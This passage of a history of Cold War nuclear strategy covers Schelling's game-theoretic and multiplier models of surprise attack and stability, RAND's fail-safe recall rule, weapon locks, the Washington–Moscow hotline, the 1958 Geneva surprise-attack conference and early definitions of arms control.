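Waiting is better as long as P₂ is less than 1 − h, which is 50 per cent in this table. If P₂ is 20 per cent, waiting is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4. If it is 80 per cent, waiting is worth −0.2 and attacking 0.1. When both sides have an 80 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, no matter what the other chooses, but a binding agreement to hold back would leave both slightly better off.

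Schelling had expected fear to accumulate. A 20 per cent risk of attack would frighten the other side, whose fright would raise the risk a little and so frighten the first side more. But in his game, the extra rounds of "he thinks I think" made no difference below a certain threshold, and above it both sides attacked at once. He got the same result when he let the players move in turn.

The game did show that a side could gain by being visibly less able to launch a surprise attack. Suppose side 2 has a 60 per cent chance of attacking irrationally and side 1 only 20 per cent. For side 1, waiting is worth 0.1 and attacking 0.2, so it attacks. Side 2 foresees this and attacks as well, and both get 0. If side 1 could not surprise side 2, it would gain nothing by attacking, so it would wait, and both could expect something better than 0. Schelling compared the two sides to distrustful business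 partners who keep separate padlocks on the company vault, and said that if one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

### How fear feeds on itself

Fear can grow by degrees in people who shoot because they are nervous. Schelling wanted to show how something similar could happen between governments that calculate, and he found his answer in the warning system. Radar operators who wait until they are certain may miss a raid, while those who react to everything may mistake a seagull for a bomber and set off a war. A frightened government can order its forces to act on weaker evidence, which makes an attack by mistake more likely even if the government never decides to attack.

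The second model uses these symbols for side 1, with matching ones for side 2:

- R₁ is the reliability of its warning system, meaning the chance that it detects a real attack in time to prevent surprise.
- B₁ is the chance that it attacks because of a false alarm. B₁ rises with R₁, since a more sensitive system makes more false reports.
- A₁ is the chance that it attacks irrationally for any other reason.
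- P₁ is its total chance of attacking by mistake or irrationally, equal to A₁ + B₁ − A₁B₁. The subtraction avoids counting the overlap twice.
- V₁ is the value it can expect overall, with peace again worth 1, simultaneous attack 0, and a successful surprise h to the attacker and −h to the victim.

Putting these together gives

V₁ = (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) + P₁(1 − P₂)h(1 − R₂) − P₂(1 − P₁)h(1 − R₁).

The first term is the chance of peace. The second is side 1's gain if it attacks alone and side 2's warning fails, and the third is side 1's loss if side 2 attacks alone and side 1's warning fails. Side 1 can choose only how sensitive to make its warning system. More sensitivity reduces the loss from surprise but makes a mistaken war more likely. As side 2 becomes more likely to attack, peace is less likely even without a false alarm, and the risk of surprise grows. Side 1 will therefore usually accept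 more false alarms, except when side 2's warning has improved so much that a mistaken attack by side 1 would rarely achieve surprise.

Let s₁ be the number of percentage points by which side 1 raises B₁ when B₂ rises by one point, and let s₂ be the number by which side 2 raises B₂ when B₁ rises by one point. An equilibrium is a pair of settings that neither side wants to change, and it is stable if the two sides return to it after a small disturbance. Schelling's condition for stability is that s₁ × s₂ is less than 1.

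Suppose a fault in side 1's radar adds one point to its chance of attacking by mistake, and that each side responds to a one-point rise in the other's chance of attacking with a half-point rise in its own. Side 2's chance then rises by half a point, side 1's by another quarter, side 2's by an eighth, and so on. Side 1's total rise is 1/(1 − s₁s₂), or about 1.33 points, where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' reaction strengths. The value of 0.5 used for both is invented.

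| s₁ | s₂ | s₁ × s₂ | Side 1's total rise | Side 2's total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.3 points | 0.7 points |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 4 points | 6 points |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 5.3 points | 4.7 points |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | no limit within the model | no limit within the model |

In the second row, side 2 overreacts to everything, but the process still stops because side 1 stays calm. In the last row, each round of alarm is larger than the one before.

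A stable equilibrium in this sense may still be very dangerous, because Schelling's condition concerns whether the two probabilities settle, and they can settle at a high level. Wilson solved the equations for one arbitrary set of numbers and found a stable equilibrium at which each side's chance of attacking by mistake was between 40 and 70 per cent.

The model also rests on the doubtful assumption that each side treats the other's setting as fixed, even though it keeps changing. A nineteenth-century model of two competing firms had used the same assumption, and William Fellner, who taught Schelling economics, had warned that firms whose predictions kept failing would begin to doubt them. Schelling partly avoided the problem by letting each side choose its setting once, without seeing the other's, which led to the same equilibrium.

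Both sides would be better off with less sensitive warning systems than they choose at that equilibrium. Schelling found that if they were equally likely to attack irrationally, and if surprise was worth no more than peace, their best equal bargain was to have no warning systems at all. He saw that they could hardly enforce a promise to be less jumpy, since neither could inspect the orders the other would follow in an emergency. They might do better to visibly reduce their capacity for surprise, or to improve the equipment, with the richer side perhaps paying for both.

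### Stability and the second strike

Schelling arrived at RAND in the late summer of 1958. By December he had written "Surprise Attack and Disarmament", which he reprinted two years later. In it he connected stability with the protected second-strike forces that Wohlstetter and his RAND colleagues had been recommending for much of the 1950s. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he wrote that the balance between two nuclear powers was stable only if neither could attack first and wipe out the other's power to retaliate.

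Schelling illustrated his theory of stability with two gunfighters. Each could kill the other with his revolver, so each was tempted to draw first. If both were sure of living long enough to shoot back with a steady aim, neither would gain by drawing first.

By this standard, some of the most frightening weapons were reassuring. A well-hidden missile that could destroy cities but not other missiles was "profoundly defensive", because its owner gained nothing by firing first. An accurate missile in the open was the worst kind, because it gave both sides a reason to fire first. Schelling thought the US Navy had to keep looking for ways to detect submarines, in case the Soviet Union found one, while hoping that none existed. He did not want the United States to be the only country with an invulnerable missile submarine, because a Soviet government that felt safe from an American first strike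 would have one less motive for attacking.

Jervis notes that early writers on arms control rarely said openly that the United States would be better off if Soviet forces were hard to destroy. Schelling did say so, and he accepted that each side's population would therefore be hostages for its government's good behaviour. Princes' children had once served the same purpose, but these hostages would not have to leave home.

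### Why more missiles could be safer

The same paper contains an example that contradicts ordinary thinking about disarmament. Suppose the United States must have 100 missiles left after a Soviet attack to retaliate heavily enough to deter one. Each Soviet missile has a 50 per cent chance of destroying the American missile it is aimed at.

If the United States has 200 missiles, one shot at each leaves about 100, so the attacker needs just over 200 shots to get below the safe number. If it has 400, one shot at each leaves 200 and a second leaves 100. If it has 800, the attacker needs three shots at each. The last row of the table extends Schelling's example by one step.

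| American missiles | Share that must be destroyed | Shots at each | Soviet missiles needed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | one half | 1 | just over 200 | 1 to 1 |
| 400 | three-quarters | 2 | just over 800 | 2 to 1 |
| 800 | seven-eighths | 3 | just over 2,400 | 3 to 1 |
| 1,600 | fifteen-sixteenths | 4 | just over 6,400 | 4 to 1 |

By this measure, a treaty that allowed each side 800 missiles would therefore be safer than one that allowed 200. Cheating would also matter less, because a country that hid 100 extra missiles would gain a dangerous advantage under the lower limit and almost none under the higher one. Brodie had made a similar point in 1946 about concealed bombs in a disarmed world.

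Schelling called the example greatly simplified and too specialised to be a strong argument for arms races. It assumes that deterrence requires 100 survivors however large the forces become, that each missile can destroy only one other, and that its chance of doing so never improves. It also assumes that the attacker fires everything together or, if he fires in waves, cannot see which targets he has already hit. This last condition, which Schelling put in a footnote, makes a considerable difference. An attacker who could see his hits would waste no shots on targets already destroyed, and would need about 600 missiles against 400 and 1,400 against 800. The ratio of attacking missiles to targets would still rise as the forces grew, but would never reach two to one.

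Accurate missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target, do more damage to the argument. The United States began deploying missiles with multiple warheads in 1970. Take two equal forces of 800 missiles, with one side firing everything at the other, and assume that each warhead succeeds or fails independently:

| Warheads per missile | Chance that each destroys its target | Missiles that survive the attack |
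|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 per cent | 400 |
| 3 | 50 per cent | 100 |
| 1 | 90 per cent | 80 |
| 3 | 90 per cent | fewer than 1 |

In the last case, the attacker need not fire all its missiles. About 267 of them could put one warhead on each of the victim's missiles and leave 80 intact, with 533 of the attacker's missiles still in reserve. Adding missiles to both sides no longer helps much, because each new missile adds three warheads to the threat against the enemy while giving the enemy only one more target. With equal forces, each side would need 100,000 missiles before the victim of an all-out attack could expect 100 of its own to survive.

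Schelling foresaw that once missiles became accurate enough, concrete might no longer protect a retaliatory force, which would then have to move or hide. He also conceded that most weapons fell between those fit only for a first strike and those fit only for retaliation. The Trident D-5, a later American missile, for example, was very hard to destroy because submarines carried it, but it was also accurate enough to threaten missiles on land.

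### Economics, game theory and the vulnerability problem

Wilson argues that Schelling's idea of stability came from macroeconomics rather than game theory. Schelling had trained in the 1940s in the tradition of John Maynard Keynes, and when the game failed to produce a spiral of fear, he returned to the methods he knew best. Critics in the 1960s took him for a game theorist because he used payoff tables, and the Nobel committee honoured him in 2005 for work in "game-theory analysis".

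Keynesian economists used much the same arithmetic for public spending. If people spend 80 cents of every extra dollar they receive, a dollar of new investment raises national income by 1 dollar, then by another 80 cents, then by another 64 cents, and so on, for a total of 5 dollars, or 1/(1 − 0.8). If they spent more than they received, the process would never settle. Schelling wrote his doctoral dissertation about models of this kind, and he had been publishing graphs for testing their stability since 1947. In 1946 he had called an economic model without a finite multiplier "explosive", and his 1958 model was likewise "stable or explosive depending on the parameter values".

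The mathematical resemblance is close, but the evidence for a direct borrowing is circumstantial. Schelling never saw a connection, either in print or in his exchanges with Wilson. Others were using similar tools. In 1957 Anatol Rapoport published an account of Lewis Fry Richardson's mathematical theory of arms races, with crossing lines that marked stable and unstable points, and Schelling called it "magnificent" in his 1960 book. Wilson replies that Schelling had already used the method for a decade and had no need to learn it from Rapoport, and that Richardson's equations were quite different.

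Wilson has a stronger case for playing down game theory. Schelling said in 1964 that blaming game theory for nuclear strategy was "not a bad guess" but a wrong one. Martin Shubik, a game theorist who reviewed the 1960 book, found little sign that Schelling had used the formal theory. Even so, the second model does not replace everything in the abandoned game. When later strategists called a balance stable, they usually meant that neither side would gain by striking first. Schelling's first model makes that comparison of payoffs directly, through h. The multiplier instead explains why a balance that is safe on an ordinary day might fail after a false alarm.

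Wilson also argues that strategists took up the word "stability" after Schelling's first paper and attached it to policies they already favoured. Schelling wrote the paper thousands of miles from RAND, and Wilson found no evidence that he had read the 1956 report on protecting SAC. Schelling did not distinguish first from second strikes in the paper, and his proposal to abolish warning systems contradicted a central part of RAND's programme. Wohlstetter had attacked the complacent belief in a "balance of terror" in November 1957 without mentioning stability. In May 1958, a month after Schelling's paper began to circulate, he criticised "optimism on the stability of the balance of terror". That September he pencilled into a draft of *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that it took ingenuity to devise "a stable equilibrium". William Kaufmann, Bernard Brodie and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard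 political scientist, had all adopted the word by 1960.

Jervis and the historian Marc Trachtenberg see a more continuous development. Jervis derives stability in a crisis from the vulnerability of weapons and the belief that war is likely, and he presents Schelling as building on Wohlstetter. Trachtenberg, in a 1991 passage that Wilson quotes, argued that the doctrine grew "in a fairly natural way" out of the earlier concern with vulnerability. Schelling's recollection partly supports them. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, reports that Schelling said *The Delicate Balance of Terror* had profoundly influenced his thinking, though that paper came out months after his first model. According to Gavin, historians still disagree about whether Brodie, Wohlstetter or Schelling had the idea first.

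The dates support Wilson's account of where the word and the model came from, but they do not show that the underlying idea was new to RAND. RAND's 1956 report had already warned that an unprotected SAC invited attack because an enemy could win only by striking first, which describes instability without using the word. Schelling added the effect of each side's fear on the other, which gave each side a reason to want the enemy's forces protected too. RAND had proposed bomber shelters, dispersal and alerts without that argument, so his theory cannot have caused those proposals, although it gave their supporters a better case for them.

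### Whether wars begin this way

When a stable balance means that neither side can sensibly start a nuclear war, a threat to start one over West Berlin is hard to believe, and an aggressor may feel freer to fight on a smaller scale. The political scientist Glenn Snyder called this the stability-instability paradox. Schelling argued in the same 1960 book that a government could instead threaten to let a crisis get out of hand. He described the brink of war as a curved slope on which a person may slip while trying not to, rather than a cliff edge from which he chooses to jump.

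Schelling was therefore recommending that governments both reduce the risk of unintended war and exploit it. Gavin regards these aims as contradictory. Wilson suggests that Schelling could hold both because he saw a risky threat as a shock to a system that would settle down again. But in the second model, the system settles only if governments do not react too strongly to each other, and they are likely to react most strongly in a crisis.

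Gavin's *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* also questions whether fear of this kind has started many wars. The strategists of the 1950s had Pearl Harbor in mind, but by December 1941 the American and Japanese governments both knew that war was likely, and the surprise was the target. The strategists also believed that mobilisation timetables had forced unwilling governments into war in 1914. Gavin writes that most historians now see that war as the result of deliberate political choices, while Jervis calls the history ambiguous and fiercely disputed.

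Neither case is conclusive for nuclear weapons, because no government in 1914 or 1941 could have lost most of its striking power within an hour. The objection does show how much Schelling had to assume, since he gave no estimate of how strongly either government would react to the other's alarm and could not have derived one from earlier wars.

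## Accidental war: recall procedures, weapon locks and the hotline

Nobody could say how likely an accidental war was, but putting bombers on faster alert plainly made a false alarm more likely to start one, because the force could not wait for radar operators to be sure an attack was real. Wilson recounts that in October 1957 General Thomas Power, LeMay's successor at SAC, was already putting up to a third of his bombers on fifteen-minute alert.

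Between 1958 and 1963 the United States adopted three precautions against accidental war: a rule that bombers would turn back unless ordered to continue, coded locks on nuclear weapons in Europe, and a direct line between Washington and Moscow. Civilian strategists played an early part in all three, though others also have a claim to credit for each.

### Launching on a false alarm

In its 1956 report on protecting SAC, RAND found that the bombers could prepare to evacuate only after the air defence command declared one of three national alerts. These alerts disrupted civilian life, so the command could declare them only on clear evidence. A well-planned raid would probably give no such evidence before the bombs fell. SAC therefore needed to act on weaker evidence, which meant reacting to some false alarms.

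RAND proposed dividing the decision in two. SAC could order preparations, including take-off, on ambiguous evidence, but a final decision to bomb or fire missiles would have to wait. Under a "fail-safe" procedure, the bombers would fly to a point fixed in advance and then return to base unless they received an order to continue. A crew whose radio failed would therefore return home, whereas if its orders had been to attack unless recalled, the same failure could have started a war.

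An example with invented figures shows the benefit of the rule. Suppose leaving the bombers on the ground during a real attack causes a loss of 1,000 units, and a needless take-off causes a loss of 1 unit in fuel, wear and the occasional crash. Taking off is then worthwhile if the chance of a real attack is above about 0.1 per cent. If the bombers could not turn back, a needless take-off would start a needless war. If that war also caused a loss of 1,000 units, the threshold would be 50 per cent.

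RAND also wanted to reduce false alarms. The air defence command counted the unidentified aircraft on its board. RAND's analysts proposed that it also consider each aircraft's speed, height and track, and apply statistical tests that manufacturers used for quality control. SAC would need stronger evidence for a more costly response.

The Air Force adopted the recall rule within eighteen months. In his 1958 *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, General Thomas White reported that 95 per cent of the aircraft tested had received the "go" word in flight. He had instructed Power on 1 March to launch the alert force automatically under fail-safe in a "defense emergency". White wrote that missiles could not turn back after a false alarm, but bombers could get into the air "without the slightest risk".

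When Power briefed Eisenhower's advisers in April, Dulles immediately warned that Soviet commanders might see the bombers coming and attack because they could not tell whether the flight was a real attack. The fail-safe procedure gave Soviet radar operators no way of knowing that the American crews would turn round.

Wilson also describes Soviet objections. In November 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told an American newspaper group that a pilot might suffer a "mental blackout" and take the slightest signal as an order to attack. The following April his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, cited a news agency report that SAC had launched bombers after meteorites and birds appeared on its radar. If the Soviet Union did the same, he said, the two fleets might meet over the Arctic and each conclude that the other was attacking.

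The procedure reasonably addressed Khrushchev's concern. According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, a crew that received a coded order to go on still had to check it with its base. The procedure did not address Dulles's or Gromyko's concerns, except through the hope that SAC would recall the bombers early.

Washington treated the matter partly as a publicity problem. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Eisenhower and Herter* records that the president was distressed that the Pentagon had apparently approved the press releases that prompted a Soviet protest. By the time the National Security Council took up his unanswered questions about the recall procedure later in 1958, officials had renamed it "Positive Control".

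The alarms continued, and in one case the safeguard was a commander's scepticism. Goldstein and Miller's *Accidental War* quotes an April 1962 newspaper report in which Power explained that he had not alerted the president because he suspected a signal failure in the warning system.

The evidence for RAND's influence is stronger for the recall procedure than for the locks or the hotline. RAND had described the same rule under the same name in a report for the Air Force's own planners. White told the Joint Chiefs that the Air Force had "developed" the concept and did not mention RAND, but a chief of staff seeking support for his policy had little reason to credit a contractor. White followed only part of RAND's advice. His order applied in a defence emergency, while RAND had wanted SAC to begin reacting well before any national alert.

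### Iklé's study and the coded locks

Until the mid-1950s, the simplest protection against an accidental nuclear explosion was to keep the nuclear core out of the bomb. In 1957 the United States began to deploy sealed weapons, which always contained everything needed for an explosion. SAC was also loading more bombs onto waiting aircraft in those years, so safety came to depend much more on switches, procedures and the people handling the weapons.

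Iklé (1958), in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves. He also wanted wider use of environmental sensors, which keep a weapon's circuits open until it has undergone the conditions of a real flight, such as a missile's acceleration.

Iklé did not invent the sensors. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) is an insider's history of the laboratory that engineered the non-nuclear parts of American weapons. It describes an Air Force safety review from January 1958, nine months before Iklé's report. The reviewers concluded that anyone who understood a new missile warhead's circuits could set it off with a little equipment and time. They proposed to rely on guards, but Bob Peurifoy, the Sandia engineer in charge, had sensing switches added instead. Iklé visited Sandia during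 his research and looked at its hardware, so he was probably learning from the engineers as well as advising them.

Iklé has a better claim to the weapon lock. Stevens, who spent three decades at Sandia, says Iklé's proposal for a lock sealed inside the warhead was perhaps the first conception of the permissive action link, a device that prevents a weapon from being armed without a code. The judgement is generous, since Stevens had every reason to credit his own laboratory. He also links Iklé's work to the screening of people in sensitive jobs and to a research programme at the Livermore weapons laboratory. He sees the same concern in a Pentagon directive of June 1960, which required "positive measures" against deliberate arming or launching without orders.

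The device came out of work on a different problem. Soldiers would carry nuclear demolition charges into place by hand, so the charges never went through a distinctive motion that a sensor could detect. Don Wilkes of Sandia had invented a switch that responded to a series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon, and the pulses could serve as a code. In 1960 two of his colleagues described the switch in a routine briefing to Harold Agnew, a division leader at Los Alamos.

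That December, Agnew went to Europe as scientific adviser to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress. The United States was supposed to keep custody of the weapons it had assigned to allied forces, but the committee came back highly critical of the arrangements. Agnew saw that Sandia's coded switch could help, because allied troops who got hold of a weapon could not readily use it without the code.

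Kennedy stopped sending more weapons to the allies after he read the committee's report, and three official groups studied the locks during 1961. The armed services were wary, and insisted on calling the device a "permissive" action link instead of "prescribed", Sandia's original term. Some of the studies concluded that guards were enough. The Joint Chiefs thought custody and control were already satisfactory, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, and were suspicious of anything that might bypass the chain of command. A State Department official objected that a lock could not stop an ally from seizing a weapon, though it would probably remove the main motive for doing so.

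Kennedy settled the argument on 6 June 1962, acting on a memorandum from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. His order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. Stevens puts the extra funding for the Atomic Energy Commission at $23 million.

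The order did not cover SAC's missiles in the United States. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (August 1963) put off a decision on locks for the new Minuteman ICBM until a feasibility study was ready. A student paper, *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005), repeats a well-known story that the Pentagon then had locks installed, but SAC set every code to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code, and Elliott notes that eight digits do not match any known category of permissive action link. The story is too uncertain to show how SAC behaved.

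The evidence of delay is firmer for ordinary safety equipment. Sandia redesigned the bomb controls in SAC's aircraft to make it harder for a crew to arm a weapon, but the services at first declined to pay for the new controls. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs, neither of which produced a nuclear explosion. Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made the bombs respond more safely in the crash, and the kits were in the supply system, but the Air Force had not yet installed them.

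RAND influenced the locks indirectly. Iklé described the idea two years before Agnew's briefing and helped to get the laboratories interested. But his subject was accidents and unauthorised acts in general, while Kennedy's order resulted from Congress's worry about allies. Sandia would probably have had a suitable switch without Iklé, since Wilkes's device had another purpose.

### The hotline

Neither fail-safe procedures nor weapon locks gave the United States a way to reassure a Soviet government that had seen American bombers take off, or to explain an explosion after it happened. Schelling addressed this problem in an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published in September 1960 and the Air Force Association's magazine reprinted that December.

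Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) begins with novels because he thought novelists had been more explicit than analysts about how an accidental war might start. He complained that public discussion of strategy had hardly dealt with the brink of war. He admired Peter Bryant's *Red Alert*, in which an American general tries to force his country into war and the two governments bargain at the last minute to avert it.

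His main argument was that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An airborne alert, for example, might cause more crashes than a ground alert and still make war less likely, because a government with some bombers safely in the air could wait before acting.

It followed that governments should prepare to talk during an emergency. After an accident, one side could tell the other what had happened, ask it to "sit still until the dust settles" and make clear that it was not treating the event as an attack. If both sides had gone on full alert, standing down would be harder, because whichever relaxed first would be exposed to the other. Schelling wanted facilities for quickly negotiating a "synchronized relaxation", and observers on call whom each government could invite to confirm that it was complying.

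This was a good account of what a hotline would be for, but others were making similar proposals. Schelling cited a February 1960 speech in which Christian Herter, Dulles's successor, suggested using observers in a crisis and exchanging information to prevent misunderstandings about events in space. In March, Jess Gorkin, the editor of the Sunday magazine *Parade*, published an open letter to Eisenhower and Khrushchev calling for a direct line. Gerard Smith, the head of policy planning at the State Department, also pressed for one. In 1961 Schelling chaired an official group on war by accident and miscalculation, but no line existed when the Cuban missile crisis began in October 1962.

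The Cuban missile crisis showed the danger of slow communication. Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October took most of a day to reach Washington in full, and he had his last messages read over Moscow radio to save time. In December, at the disarmament talks in Geneva, the United States proposed a direct link between the two governments. They signed an agreement on 20 June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August. It carried typed messages, which gave each side time to translate and think. Neither leader had to believe what he read, so the line was likely to help most when both wanted to avoid a war.

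The case for RAND's influence on the hotline is weak. Schelling was at Harvard when he wrote the article, and the idea was simple enough for several people to have had it independently. He made perhaps the best argument for it, but the crisis did more to persuade the two governments.

### Cost and control

All three measures were cheap compared with the $1.7 billion of bomber shelters that the Air Force refused to build. RAND estimated that everything it proposed to speed up SAC's response would cost about $350 million over six years, and fail-safe required little more than rules, practice and better radio. The hotline needed only cables, a back-up radio link and teleprinters. None of the three required anyone to give up bombers or missiles, so officials could support them without reopening the dispute over the size of the forces.

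The locks met much more resistance than fail-safe because of how each affected a commander's freedom, not because of cost. Fail-safe let Power launch his bombers earlier, on evidence that would otherwise have been too weak to justify a launch. A lock could leave an officer unable to fire his weapon because the code had not arrived, perhaps in the middle of an attack. The Joint Chiefs doubted that any one device could improve both safety and readiness, and their doubt was reasonable in the case of the locks.

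## Arms control as a part of military strategy, 1958–1961

The recall rule, the locks and the hotline did little to change the two sides' forces. A more ambitious idea was that governments preparing to fight each other might also reach an understanding about which weapons to build, where to put them and how ready to keep them. American officials encountered this idea in 1958, when they had to decide what their delegation could say at a conference on surprise attack. Three years later there was a textbook on the subject and a government agency responsible for it.

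### The Geneva conference

Eisenhower had proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's territory from the air. In July 1958 Khrushchev wrote to him about preventing surprise attack, and the two governments agreed to send experts to Geneva that autumn. Dulles asked James Killian, the president's science adviser, for a technical study. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, Killian thought such a study would not mean much because the technical questions were too entangled with military and political ones.

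Eisenhower was inclined to agree, and a group from several agencies took on the work under George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist. Its members included LeMay, by then vice chief of staff of the Air Force. The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958) reported in August that observers who only watched and reported could not greatly reduce the threat of a massive attack. The two sides would probably also have to limit the size, type, location or readiness of their forces.

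The Joint Chiefs wanted the delegation to discuss only inspection. In *Memorandum From Minshull to Killian* (1958), one of Killian's staff summarised officers' private objections. They argued that controls on bombers and missiles would hurt the United States most, because it relied on great strength in a few kinds of weapon to offset more varied Soviet forces. They also expected a technical discussion to turn into a political commitment. They believed this had just happened with nuclear testing, where a successful meeting of experts had pushed the country towards a suspension before any inspection system existed.

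Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defence, feared that any talk of limits would let the Soviet Union revive its old proposals to "ban the bomb". The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records Killian's reply that every technical analysis he had seen showed more observation would be of little value against missiles. The officials moved towards a compromise that would let the delegation study limits while it prepared but require it to ask Washington before discussing them at Geneva.

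William Foster, a businessman and former deputy secretary of defence, led the delegation. Kistiakowsky was a delegate. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also went, according to a declassified account of the science advisers' work held in ICAAD's online archive. The Online Archive of California's *Register of the Albert J. and Roberta Wohlstetter papers* lists Wohlstetter as an adviser. He was the delegation's link to RAND, but the official memoranda on its instructions and conclusions do not mention him, so his influence is hard to judge.

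The conference opened on 10 November with five countries from each alliance. Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet first deputy foreign minister, said that reliable safeguards required a complete ban on nuclear weapons, the closure of foreign bases and cuts in conventional forces. A Soviet note, reproduced in TASS's *USSR Note on Surprise Attack Conference* (1958), called it useless to consider surprise attack without some steps towards disarmament. Foster kept to technical matters. Moscow radio noted that he spoke of "reducing" the danger of surprise attack, while Kuznetsov spoke of "preventing" it.

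The delegations also had different attacks in mind. The Soviet Union proposed control posts at railway junctions, large ports and main roads, and aerial photography for 800 kilometres on either side of the line dividing Europe. These measures might have detected an army massing for an invasion, but they would have done little against missiles launched from deep inside the Soviet Union. The Soviet side refused to discuss its long-range missiles, while Soviet broadcasters complained of American bombers carrying nuclear weapons towards the Soviet frontier.

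The delegations adjourned on 18 December, after more than five weeks, with no agenda and no date to resume. The Press' *Conference at Geneva* (1958) reported Kuznetsov's charge that the West had turned the meeting "into a means of preparing a surprise attack", because control posts on Soviet soil would gather military information.

### What the Americans took home

Kistiakowsky had come to a similar conclusion from the opposite side. Another memorandum of a conference with Eisenhower records his growing private concern about the inspection system his own delegation was recommending. The system would show the Soviet Union where American forces were, how ready they were and how they were protected. If it then failed to warn of a Soviet attack, that information would have helped the attacker.

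He and the military men in the group came to favour inspection combined with limits. The two governments might cap the number of missiles, the number of aircraft in the air at one time, or the number of missile submarines on station. Inspectors checking an agreed total would have plenty of time, whereas warning of an attack has to arrive within minutes to be useful. The group's position was close to what the interagency group had concluded in August, before officials told the delegation to avoid the subject.

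It was also closer to the Soviet position than anyone had admitted at Geneva, since both sides now thought inspection alone was not enough. Broader instructions might still not have produced an agreement, because Kuznetsov wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, while Kistiakowsky wanted to keep them under a ceiling.

The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among John Foster Dulles, Department of State Officials* and outside advisers records the account Foster gave Dulles early in 1959. He had learned that Soviet secrecy had a military purpose and wasn't just a psychological quirk. Hiding a missile base protected it as well as concrete would, so a Soviet government that admitted inspectors would be giving up part of its defence. Foster reported that the participants agreed more talks on the same narrow basis would be useless. Even many of the Pentagon officers on his staff now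 wanted to explore possible agreements.

The Americans had also been badly prepared. Soviet delegates saw the weak points in Western proposals at once, which led Kistiakowsky to believe that the Soviet Union had kept an able group working on disarmament since 1945. Killian asked for a sustained programme of study, and Eisenhower agreed. The president's science advisers urged this again in a recommendation that Killian passed on in *Letter From Killian to Herter*.

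### Cambridge, 1960

Much of this study took place outside the government. Seminars on arms limitation had been meeting around Boston for two years, but participants had very little to read on the subject. In his foreword to Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), Wiesner wrote that even the classified literature contained little about it, so secrecy did not explain the shortage.

Gerald Holton, editor of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' journal Daedalus, decided late in 1959 that there was enough good work on arms control for a special issue. Wiesner chaired the editorial board, the MIT mathematician Donald Brennan was guest editor, and the Johnson Foundation of Racine, Wisconsin, provided the money. On 20 and 21 May 1960 most of the contributors discussed their drafts in private with about forty other people. Iklé, Rowen and Wohlstetter came from RAND. Officials who worked on disarmament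 at the State Department and in the White House science office also took part.

The issue appeared that autumn with twenty essays. Herman Kahn wrote about the hazards of the arms race, Edward Teller about openness, Henry Kissinger about limited war, and the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm in favour of unilateral disarmament. Holton called the issue a handbook. All the contributors wrote from an American point of view, partly because the US Senate would have to accept any treaty.

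Discussions continued in Cambridge, Massachusetts, through the summer. Morton Halperin, a young political scientist whom Schelling had brought to Harvard from Yale, wanted a short book that would cover the whole subject. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), Halperin badgered Schelling into writing it with him. They published *Strategy and Arms Control* in 1961.

### Three aims

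Schelling and Halperin called arms control an "enlargement on the scope of military strategy". They argued that potential enemies have some interests in common, and they named three:

- avoiding a war that neither side wants;
- minimising the costs and risks of the arms competition;
- limiting the scope and violence of a war if one happens.

The third aim is the least obvious, since people usually think arms control has failed once war breaks out. Schelling had taken it up in his *Daedalus* essay, which the journal reprinted as *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling 2005). Suppose the Soviet Union started a nuclear war by mistake and offered to surrender. The United States would have to decide within an hour or so whether to believe the offer, with no way to check that the remaining Soviet missiles were out of action. Ending a war before both sides ran out of weapons would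 require inspectors, communications and an agreed way of standing down. Schelling thought the two governments should consider these needs in advance.

The three aims can conflict. Making retaliation more certain may make war less likely but more destructive if it comes, and protecting weapons costs money. Schelling gave the example of a ban on "dirty" bombs, which produce heavy fallout. The ban would save lives in a war, but it might also weaken deterrence, because fallout makes retaliation more terrible while acting too slowly to be much use to a surprise attacker. He did not say which consideration should take priority.

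Bernard Brodie later disputed most of these aims. According to the Stimson Center's summary of his 1976 article, he argued that the chance of war between the superpowers was extremely low and that arms control could do little to change it. He also argued that only very small arsenals would make a war much less destructive. He had more sympathy for the aim of saving money, which Schelling had treated as optional.

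Other definitions from the same months were narrower or vaguer, and Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) quotes several. Kissinger wanted an "equilibrium" between retaliatory forces. Brennan's basic goal was to reduce the hazards of existing policies by more than any new hazards the controls added. Robert Bowie, who directed Harvard's Center for International Affairs, defined arms control to include "any agreement among several powers" that regulated some part of their military capability.

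Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar working in London, published *The Control of the Arms Race* in 1961. He defined arms control as restraint that states exercise internationally over their armaments policy, including the level, character, deployment and use of weapons. Schelling and Halperin defined it by its purpose, so their definition covers some cooperation that Bull's may not. For example, Schelling suggested that each country might let the other build radar posts on its soil, to give both better warning. This would serve the first of the three aims, but it is hard to call it restraint.

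### More weapons, more money and no trust

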